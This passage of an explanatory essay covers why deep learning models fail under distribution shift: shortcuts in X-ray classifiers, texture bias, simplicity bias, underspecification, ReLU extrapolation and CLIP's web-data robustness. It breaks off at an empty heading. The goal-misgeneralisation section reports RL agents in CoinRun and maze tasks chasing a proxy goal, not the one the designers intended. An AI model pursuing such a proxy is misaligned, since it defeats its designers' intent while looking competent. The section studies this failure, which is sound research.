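# Why deep learning systems are brittle, and whether compositional or modular models generalise better

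## What do brittleness, compositionality and modularity mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers supply examples instead of writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of parameters, and it underlies current systems for recognising images, translating text and holding conversations. These networks can do very well on inputs like their training examples but badly on inputs that differ, sometimes even when the new input only rearranges familiar parts. One long-standing proposal is to give networks more structure, so that they represent parts separately and recombine them, or to build them out of reusable pieces. Researchers disagree about whether designers have to build in that structure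 or networks can learn it from data.

### Training and test scores

Take a network that should tell cats from dogs in photographs. It takes a picture x and returns an answer f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. The engineers have n pictures, each with its correct label y. A loss function ℓ assigns each answer a number that grows as the answer gets further from the label, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

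(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

The usual training method is gradient descent. It calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. A language model trains in much the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word, or piece of a word, as the correct answer.

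Engineers normally set part of the collection aside before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. This catches a network that has only memorised its examples, but the set-aside pictures come from the same source as the rest. The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples came, along with how often each occurs. An ordinary test score estimates average performance only on new inputs from that distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language systems, reports that good scores on such tests have often been a poor guide to the harder kinds of generalisation that people want.

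Suppose that most of the cats in the collection sit on sofas and most of the dogs stand on grass. A network could sort the pictures largely by their backgrounds. The background would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. The set-aside pictures have the same sofas and grass, so the network would still score well on them.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it very rarely or never. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change in the input that should not matter, or that a competent person would handle. A model can receive an OOD input without showing brittleness if it still performs well. There is no agreed threshold for a "large" loss. Failing to identify a dog in a photograph does not count as brittleness if the photograph is too dark for anyone to make out the dog.

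Changes in the correct answers are a separate problem from changes in the inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) splits the data into two factors, p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), how answers depend on inputs. If only p(x) changes, the old rule still holds, and a learner that found it can keep using it. If p(y | x) changes, for example because someone swaps the two labels, the old examples are misleading, and failure on the new ones is weak evidence that the learner is poor.

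### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is one of style or noise, where the content stays the same but the surface differs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. Other examples are blur, a new camera, a reworded question, and changes that people would barely notice, such as a database returning its columns in a different order.

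A network's accuracy can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if every case is of a familiar kind. *Plex* (2022), a paper on making large models more dependable, gives the example of a network that trains on all kinds of dogs and then meets only terriers. In an invented example, a network is right on 95% of pictures of common breeds and 50% of pictures of rare ones. If common breeds make up 90% of the pictures, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If they make up only 10%, accuracy falls to 54.5%. The network is exactly as good at each group as before, but the higher average hid its weakness on rare breeds.

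Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. For example, a network trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles would need it to recognise a blue square. The set of combinations that appear in the training data is called its support. *Contextures* (2025) applies the same notion to inputs in general, to separate changes that stay inside the old support from changes that may leave it. Unlike the terriers, the blue square lies outside the support.

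The last change is in the size of the problem. A network trained to add up to five numbers may have to add twelve, or one trained on sentences may face a sentence with more nested clauses than any in its examples. The operations are familiar, but the network must chain more of them together. Researchers often call success at this "length generalisation".

Outside the laboratory, several things usually change at once. A hospital may buy a new scanner, which changes the style of its images, and also start to treat different patients, which changes how common each disease is. Experimenters vary one thing at a time so that they can tell what caused a fall in accuracy.

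### Unreliability

A model can also fail when nothing about the input has changed. This is unreliability, which is easy to confuse with brittleness. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, weighted by the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes how agents, systems in which a model carries out a task by operating a computer, can succeed at a task once and fail when the identical task runs again.

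In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency and robustness separately. For consistency, they run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For robustness, they divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones and cap the result at 1. An agent that fails every time a date has the day before the month is brittle, even though it is consistent on those tasks. An agent that completes 70% of its runs whatever the date format is robust but unreliable.

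A single failure on a reworded question is weak evidence of brittleness, since the model might also have failed the original wording on a second attempt. To demonstrate brittleness, an experimenter has to run both versions many times and compare the failure rates.

### Wholes and their parts

The vocabulary for describing how parts combine comes mostly from the study of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the principle of compositionality is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts together determine the meaning of the whole. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but can differ in meaning because the words fill different positions. Idioms such as "pull strings" are the usual difficult cases for the principle. The idea also applies to pictures, computer programs or tasks with several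 steps, as long as someone can say what the parts are and how they join.

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out two limits of the principle of compositionality. The principle concerns a language and does not specify what would make a person or a network compositional. It also has almost no content until someone specifies the parts, because it holds trivially if every sentence is treated as an indivisible unit with its own meaning. Researchers therefore test for narrower abilities, two of which matter most.

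Systematicity means that anyone who can handle some combinations of parts can also handle their rearrangements. For example, someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The term comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who used it in 1988 to argue against neural networks as models of the mind.

Productivity is the ability to handle combinations longer or deeper than any seen in training. Someone who has only read or heard sentences as short as "the dog chased the cat" can understand "the dog chased the cat that chased the mouse that ate the cheese".

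Systematicity comes in degrees, because a combination can be new in more than one way. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. At the weak end, a learner can handle a new sentence only if it has already seen each word in the same grammatical position. For example, it may have seen "Mary" as the object of a verb in other sentences before it first sees "John loves Mary". At the strong end, it can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training. Two experiments can therefore both test new combinations but be quite different in difficulty.

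People's ability to understand new combinations of familiar words also has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "within a watch", which people may not understand even if they understand "within an hour" and "without a watch". Some rearrangements of sensible phrases don't make sense, so a fair test has to leave them out.

### Why examples cannot cover every combination

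If objects vary in four attributes, such as shape, colour, size and texture, and each attribute has ten possible values, there are 4 × 10 = 40 values, or parts, to learn, and they can form 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. A picture of one object shows four parts at once, so ten well-chosen pictures could show all 40 parts, but showing every combination would take at least 10,000 pictures.

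With k attributes of n values each, there are k × n parts and n^k combinations. If each attribute has ten values, four attributes give 10,000 combinations, which a small dataset of pictures could cover. Ten attributes give 100 parts and ten billion combinations, and a million different pictures would cover at most one combination in ten thousand. Ordinary scenes and sentences vary in far more than ten ways, so no dataset covers all the combinations, and a model that can handle only the combinations it has seen will always encounter some it can't handle.

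A learner that learned the parts and how they combine could in principle fill those gaps from far fewer examples. How many it needs depends on which combinations it sees, particularly on whether shared parts connect them.

### Inductive bias

Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, recount an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its 100 sentences joins one name to one predicate. One speaker could know twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them. Another could know 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. Nobody could tell the two speakers apart using only those 100 sentences, so Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence. Only the speaker with the rule could then use the name with the other nine predicates.

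Many settings of a network's parameters may fit the training examples equally well and differ only on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these solutions rather than another. Given the sequence 2, 4, 8, most people continue with 16 because doubling comes to mind first, although the formula n² − n + 2 also fits all three numbers and gives 14 next. In a network, the bias can come from the architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), the training procedure or the starting values of the parameters.

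A designer can also deliberately build in an inductive bias, which helps to the extent that it matches the problem, though no bias suits every problem. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, built a network that produces an image by copying pixels from another image, with a bias towards moving whole rows and columns. They intended this bias to help with sliding a shape across a grid and to hinder rotating it.

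### Modules

Modularity is a more ambitious way to build in a preference. A module is a part of a model that has its own parameters, does one job and can be reused in different combinations. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes two other components of a modular system: a routing function, which selects the modules for a given input or task, and an aggregation function, which combines their outputs. The designer can specify either one by hand or leave it to training. The survey gives the example of Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for grammatical analysis. Engineers can train one module on Guaraní and another on grammatical analysis in languages that do have such data, then combine them to analyse Guaraní grammar, even though neither module was trained on that combination.

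A monolithic network is one whose parameters the designer has not divided into modules. Every task uses the same parameters, and any specialisation within the network has to develop during training.

*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) distinguishes structural modularity, where components have separate parameters, from functional modularity, where components take on specialised roles that the system can reuse. Designers can impose structural modularity, but they can only encourage functional modularity, because training might give all the work to one component or spread every job across all of them.

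### Behaviour, representation and architecture

The word "compositional" often covers three different claims. The behavioural claim is that the model gives correct answers on new combinations. The representational claim is that the network's internal representation (the pattern of numbers inside it while it processes an input) keeps the input's parts distinct and records how they fit together. The architectural claim is that the designer divided the network into modules. A system can satisfy any one of these without the other two.

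Behaviour can look compositional even when the process that produces it is not. Evans's speaker answers every question about the toy language correctly by relying on 100 memorised facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point about people. A linguist can analyse the phrase "better late than never" word by word, but speakers may retrieve it whole from memory.

A system can also represent information correctly and still behave incorrectly. Vegner and colleagues compare this to a child who understands that a hidden toy still exists but does not reach for it because they are distracted or bored. In a machine, one stage might correctly encode who loves whom, and a later stage might discard that information before the machine answers.

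A monolithic network can have an orderly internal structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one form this could take. The scheme, which doesn't require separate modules, ties a code for each word to a role, such as subject or object, and then adds up the pairs. Adding up the word codes alone would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total.

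Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that separable functions do not require specialised neurons, the individual units whose activity makes up a representation. For example, two neurons might have activities a + b and a − b, where a is a quantity for one task and b a quantity for another. Each neuron mixes the two tasks, but the sum of their activities depends only on a, and the difference only on b. Examining the neurons one at a time would miss this complete separation.

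Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. The design of an architecture shows whether it has divisions, but not what those divisions do. For the other claims, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence in three levels. The weakest is accuracy on a standard benchmark, where the test questions may resemble the training questions more closely than they appear to. Stronger evidence comes from deliberately varying the structure of the questions beyond the patterns of training and checking whether the model still applies the rules. The strongest requires recovering an explicit set of rules from the network's internal states and showing that those rules predict its answers.

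## Why do trained networks fail when the data change?

### What a low error guarantees

Write L̂(θ) for the average loss on the n training examples, which training tries to make small. Engineers want something slightly different, a small expected loss on inputs that the network has not met:

L_P(θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

Here P is the training distribution, and E is the average over every example (x, y) that P could produce, weighted by how often P produces it. Statistical learning theory links the two quantities. In the simplest case a learner picks one of M candidate rules, every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the examples are independent draws from P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate rule satisfies

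L_P(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

With a million candidate rules, 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is just under 0.01. A rule that gets 3% of the training examples wrong will then, with 99% confidence, get at most 4% of new ones wrong. Real networks have so many possible parameter settings that this version of the bound is useless for them, but engineers can instead test a network on examples they kept out of training. The network is already fixed before this test, so M = 1, and 10,000 examples are enough to show, again with 99% confidence, that its true error is at most about 1.5 percentage points above its measured error.

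Both calculations assume that the new inputs also come from P. If they come from another distribution Q, the expected loss is

L_Q(θ) = L_P(θ) + [L_Q(θ) − L_P(θ)]

Training and ordinary testing limit the first term but not the bracketed term. In general, the tightest upper bound on the bracketed term is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of examples. If Q matches P except that 30% of its inputs are of a kind P never produces, such as new combinations of familiar parts, the distance is 0.3 and the error could rise by up to 30 percentage points. The error might not rise at all, but a good score on test data from P is no evidence of whether it will.

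The objective also gives very little weight to inputs that P rarely produces. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The training data were a million random starting boards, each with a solution from a conventional algorithm. The model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards, but it failed on a board one move from completion and on a completed board, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

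Only about one random board in three million is easy, meaning within 20 moves of the solution. The training set therefore more likely than not contained no easy boards, and a model that failed on all of them would lose about 0.00003 percentage points of average accuracy. How hard an input is for a person is a poor guide to how far it lies from the training distribution. The failure looks absurd because people learn the easy boards first.

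### Shortcuts

Besides struggling with rare inputs, a network can learn the wrong rule for common ones. Suppose it has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common in its training pictures. The background (pasture or desert) correctly identifies the animal in 95% of pictures, and the animal's shape, as far as the network can make it out, does so in 90%. If the errors are independent, the two cues disagree in 140 of every 1,000 pictures, and the background is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45. To make the fewest training errors, the network should therefore follow the background whenever the cues disagree, which means its answers never depend on the shape.

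So the network has optimised successfully, because the background rule is the best one available by the measure the engineers chose. In a zoo, where background and animal are unrelated, the background rule's accuracy would drop to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while a shape rule would stay at 90%. If somebody reversed the old relation by photographing cows mostly in deserts and camels mostly in pastures, the background rule would be right only 5% of the time. The two rules are equally accurate when one picture in nine has an unrelated background, and the shape rule is better when the proportion is higher.

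Hospital data gave an early and worrying real case. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, collected about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Around 34% of the films from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could identify a film's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge. Ranking patients by hospital alone was enough to give an AUC of 0.86. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A network trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.93 on new films from those two systems, but 0.82 on films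 from Indiana University.

Many public datasets for detecting COVID-19 took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any trace of the source almost perfectly predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) trained networks on such data. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on X-rays held out from training, but only between roughly 0.70 and 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers then mapped which pixels affected the networks' answers, and used a second network to alter X-rays until they looked positive or negative. Both methods suggested that the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders, as well as on the lungs.

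A new hospital also has different patients and scanners, so these falls in AUC don't measure shortcut use alone. The altered films are better evidence of shortcut use because they show which features the networks used.

### Texture and shape

Experiments on photographs of everyday objects allow tighter control. Most of the classic ones concern convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image and combine the results over many layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, proposed that these networks recognise objects mainly by texture, rather than by building up an outline layer by layer, as researchers had commonly assumed. The paper noted that networks limited to small patches of a picture already did well on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, so recognition there "could,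 in principle, be achieved through texture recognition alone".

To test whether networks rely on shape or texture, researchers made 1,280 pictures in 16 categories in which the two cues conflict. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes some of them, including a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin and a bear made of aluminium cans. Among answers that matched either cue, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of the period.

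The second half of the experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same architecture on the result. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. The network trained on ordinary photographs had the correct label among its first five guesses for 93% of ordinary photographs and 16% of repainted ones. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 79% on those and 83% on ordinary photographs, which it had not seen in training.

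This is hard to reconcile with the view that architecture alone fixes a network's preference for texture or shape. Kayyam (2026) comes close to that view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. He or she argues that the design of convolutional networks without feedback connections makes them texture-biased, that more data or altered images will not cure this, and that much of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from methodology. By contrast, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) obtained networks that rely on shape by changing the training to imitate how human sight develops after birth, from blurred and pale to sharp and colourful.

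Part of the disagreement is about what counts as shape. A network could label the elephant-skin cat "cat" because of the curve of one ear, without using the whole outline. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues that supports this possibility. They took silhouettes that networks classified correctly and cut tiny serrations along the edges. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people had no difficulty. So a network may rely less on texture and still depend on local detail. In that narrower sense, Kayyam could be right about convolutional networks, even though the share of answers based on shape is easy to change.

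*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests models on pairs of pictures made of the same patches, arranged to show different objects, so local detail alone cannot distinguish them. A control network that sees only small patches performs at chance. Models vary widely in how often they classify both pictures in a pair correctly, and those that do well also rely less on backgrounds and are more robust to noise. The paper argues that designers need not choose between texture and shape, since a good recogniser should use both.

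The gap between networks and people has not closed. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (PLOS ONE, May 2026) tested people and five high-performing networks on cue-conflict objects. When only the outline carried information about shape, the networks classified the objects by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, while people identified the shape correctly in 87%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the experimenters told people which cue to report and could not instruct the networks. But the instructions cannot explain the whole difference, because the networks gave either the shape or the texture answer in only 61% of trials. The networks leaned slightly towards shape, and their larger problem was failing to recognise either the shape or the texture in more than a third of trials.

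In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to a Swiss newspaper report, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture without an outline. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall form. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

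The sample includes so many designs that a quirk of one architecture can't explain the result. The result fits a preference for local cues, but silhouettes are also unusual inputs for a network trained on photographs, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) still describes reliance on texture and background as common in deep networks. The extent to which much larger training sets reduce this reliance is a separate question.

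### Cues that are easy to learn

In the cow example, the network relied on the background because it was the more accurate cue. Networks can also rely on one cue over another when both are perfectly accurate, because gradient descent learns the easier one first. This is called simplicity bias, and a very small model can show how it works.

Let the label y be +1 or −1. Cue A is strong and has the value 3y. Cue B is faint and has the value y. The model adds them up with two adjustable weights, f = a × A + b × B, and both weights start at zero. Let m = y × f, which is large when the model is confidently right, and use the common loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). Each step of gradient descent then raises a by an amount proportional to 3g and b by an amount proportional to g, where

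g = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The factor g measures how much error remains. It starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.007 by the time m reaches 5, when both weights have nearly stopped changing. Since a always grows three times as fast as b, and A is three times as strong as B, cue A supplies nine-tenths of the output throughout, and the model follows A whenever the cues conflict. At m = 5, A supplies 4.5 and B supplies 0.5. If cue A had been missing from the data, training would have continued until B supplied all 5. Researchers use the term gradient starvation for this effect, in which the model learns little about B because A has already removed the error that would have driven the learning.

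Harshay Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an extreme version of this in real networks. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half predicted the label well. The networks classified these pictures almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers chose the digits at random, even though networks trained on the photographs alone can tell cars from trucks well.

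Most solutions that fit a network's training examples fail on new inputs, and this same bias towards simple solutions is a common explanation for why training tends to find one that works. The bias does harm when the simple cue it favours stops working in new data.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes chance, rather than accuracy or simplicity, determines which solution a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) introduces this problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and recovers after D days on average. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow at the rate β − 1/D.

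Suppose the early data show growth of 0.2 per day. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 5. With the first pair, each patient initially infects β × D = 3 others, and the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak. With the second, each patient initially infects 2 others, and the predicted peak is about 15%. Fitting the early curve more carefully would not help choose between the forecasts, because both pairs of values fit it equally well.

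D'Amour and colleagues then showed that ordinary deep learning has this problem. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random choices involved in every training run, such as the starting values of the parameters. All the copies scored about 76% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated versions of the pictures, the average was far lower and the standard deviation was roughly twenty times as large. They found the same pattern in a medical system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, where copies that were practically identical on the standard test differed noticeably on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

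An ordinary test score therefore doesn't help an engineer pick a network that handles pixelated pictures well. The low average is the kind of brittleness that shortcuts can cause. The spread around that average is a further problem, because one network's result on changed inputs may be a poor guide to how another network trained by the same procedure will perform. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that match the intended use, which can at least distinguish between the networks after training.

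### Far outside the data

A network also has to produce an output when its inputs are larger than any it has seen, and its architecture largely determines what that output looks like. Most networks of the last decade have used the rectified linear unit (ReLU) or a close relative. A ReLU outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise returns the input unchanged. A plain feedforward network of ReLUs therefore computes a piecewise linear function. With one input, the function's graph is a chain of finitely many straight segments, so beyond the last joint it is a straight line.

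Keyulu Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a ReLU network's output becomes nearly linear along straight lines from the origin soon after the data end. Their theorem covers very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. For a fixed direction v, the change in output between the points tv and (t + h)v approaches a constant times h as t grows, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t.

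A network trained on y = x² with values of x between 0 and 2 may fit that range very closely. The curve's slope at x = 2 is 4, and if the network continues with that slope, its answer at x = 10 is 4 + 4 × 8 = 36, but the correct answer is 100. More examples between 0 and 2 would not help, nor would a lower training error.

Xu and colleagues also found when extrapolation succeeds. If the true function is itself linear and the training data cover enough directions, the network can learn it everywhere. This suggests putting the non-linear steps of a problem into the architecture and leaving only linear ones to be learned. Finding the shortest route through a road network is one of their examples. A classical algorithm repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start:

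new distance of u = minimum, over neighbours v, of (distance of v + length of the road from v to u)

If the architecture takes the minimum by design, the trained part only has to add two numbers, which is a linear operation. If the architecture instead adds up the messages from neighbouring towns, the trained part has to approximate the minimum, and the approximation fails beyond the training range. In experiments, the version with the built-in minimum extrapolated well to new graphs and the other did not, but the designer had to know that the task needed a minimum.

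### Goals

An agent can also fail by keeping its skills in new conditions but using them to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions earn, not from labelled examples. The main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. Each level is different, but in training the coin was always at the far right end.

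When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over the gaps and avoided the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, so the coin's position served as a shortcut for the aim of getting the coin.

Two further experiments make it less likely that this is peculiar to one game. In the first, an agent was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. It kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved. In the second, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped. When keys became plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

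In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin much more often when the coin was placed at random in a small share of the training levels, around 2%. Without this change in the data, better jumping would only have made the agent reach the wrong place more reliably. An engineer who saw only the score might wrongly conclude that the agent was brittle and needed more practice at the game.

### What structure could repair

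The 2% figure shows that a little evidence can be enough if it favours the intended aim over the other. A million extra levels with the coin at the end would have fit both aims equally well. An architecture with one module for coins and another for walls would not have helped either, if training could connect either module to the controls. The agent would represent both aims cleanly, but nothing in its experience would favour the intended one. The designer could solve this by connecting the coin module to the controls, but the aim would then come from the designer rather than from training.

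Structure helps more when the data contain the answer but the learner uses them poorly, as with the cows and camels. In 45 of the 1,000 pictures, the shape indicated the right animal and the background indicated the wrong one. A learner that kept the two cues separate could therefore recognise an animal in a zoo, once it was made to stop relying on backgrounds. Ordinary networks sometimes keep that information too. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson, 2022) used pictures of land birds and water birds in which 95% of the training backgrounds matched the bird. The trained networks were right only about three-quarters of the time on the combination of bird and background they handled worst. Retraining only the final layer on a small set with balanced backgrounds raised that accuracy above 90%,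 so the frozen layers must already have represented the birds well enough.

Separate parts could also protect a faint cue from gradient starvation if each part has to predict the label by itself. If the model instead adds up their outputs and trains on the total, as in the example with cues A and B, the part that uses the strong cue will still remove the error that the part with the faint cue would have learned from. The starvation comes from the shared loss, so dividing the parameters into modules does not prevent it.

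## Has training on far more data made models less brittle?

Most of the image networks described so far learned from a single collection, such as ImageNet or medical images from a few hospitals. Developers now train models on hundreds of millions of images or vast amounts of text from the web. These models are much more accurate on many kinds of changed input, but it is harder to tell whether they also generalise better. A model can do well on sketches because it recognises objects in an unfamiliar style, or because its training data included plenty of sketches.

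### Image models trained on the web

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions. It consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers u, and the other turns a caption into a list v of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

for an image and its own caption, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, researchers write a caption for every category, such as "a photo of a dog", and pick the caption most similar to the picture. They can therefore test CLIP on ImageNet's categories without training it on ImageNet's labels.

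In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues compared a large CLIP model with ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. On sketches of the same categories, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in odd positions and from odd angles, the scores were 32.6% and 72.3%. The gap was widest on ImageNet-A (2.7% against 77.1%), but that set consists of photographs that a closely related network got wrong, so ResNet-101 was bound to do badly.

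Researchers call this kind of advantage effective robustness. Among networks trained on ImageNet, a model's score on ordinary photographs predicts its score on changed ones. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's score on changed photographs exceeds that prediction. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's advantage to the distribution of its training images and found that the captions, the training objective and the number of images mattered little. They did not identify which property of the distribution was responsible.

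### Near-copies and familiar styles

OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, but other researchers trained versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images that anyone could search and edit. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had duplicates.

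That correlation could mislead, since a common object drawn in a standard way may be both easy to recognise and frequent on the web. So the researchers trained CLIP again on filtered data. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, using another CLIP model to measure similarity, and removed every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that picture. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

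When the researchers removed close matches to the sketches from the training data, accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend among ImageNet-trained networks predicts about 14% for a model with the same score on ordinary photographs, so close matches explained about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. Removing the close matches to six test sets at once lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points on sketches and other artistic renditions and barely changed it on the four sets of photographs.

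However, removing the images closest to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats in the training data. The paper raises the possibility that CLIP learns about sketches from the cat sketches and about dogs from photographs, then combines the two. That would be compositional generalisation, with style and object as the parts.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed the whole style instead. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural pictures (mostly photographs), renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures) or ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, setting the threshold so that about 98% of the images accepted into a group belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also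 found that the edited data from the 2023 study still contained at least 11 million renditions.

They trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of about 57 million images each and tested it on sets they had cleaned in the same way.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

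When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, to about the level of ImageNet-trained networks with the same accuracy on photographs. The relative loss hardly changed as the researchers increased the training set from 4 million to 57 million images. They expect a similar loss with larger sets, though some current models train on far more than 57 million images.

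The photographs did help somewhat. A model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in its training data to reach a given accuracy on them. The model trained only on photographs also kept the usual CLIP advantage on harder photographs, such as those in ObjectNet. But the researchers had not filtered photographs taken from odd viewpoints out of the training data, so the advantage could also come from having trained on similar images.

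The two studies are compatible. CLIP apparently needs examples of a style, but not a close match for each object in that style. This looks like recombination, although the 2023 study removed images by similarity, not by category, so some sketches of dogs probably stayed in the data. The 2024 study also bears on the dispute about texture. It separated photographs from renditions largely by whether the image kept fine texture, and training on tens of millions of photographs did not make CLIP perform well without it.

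### School problems with small changes

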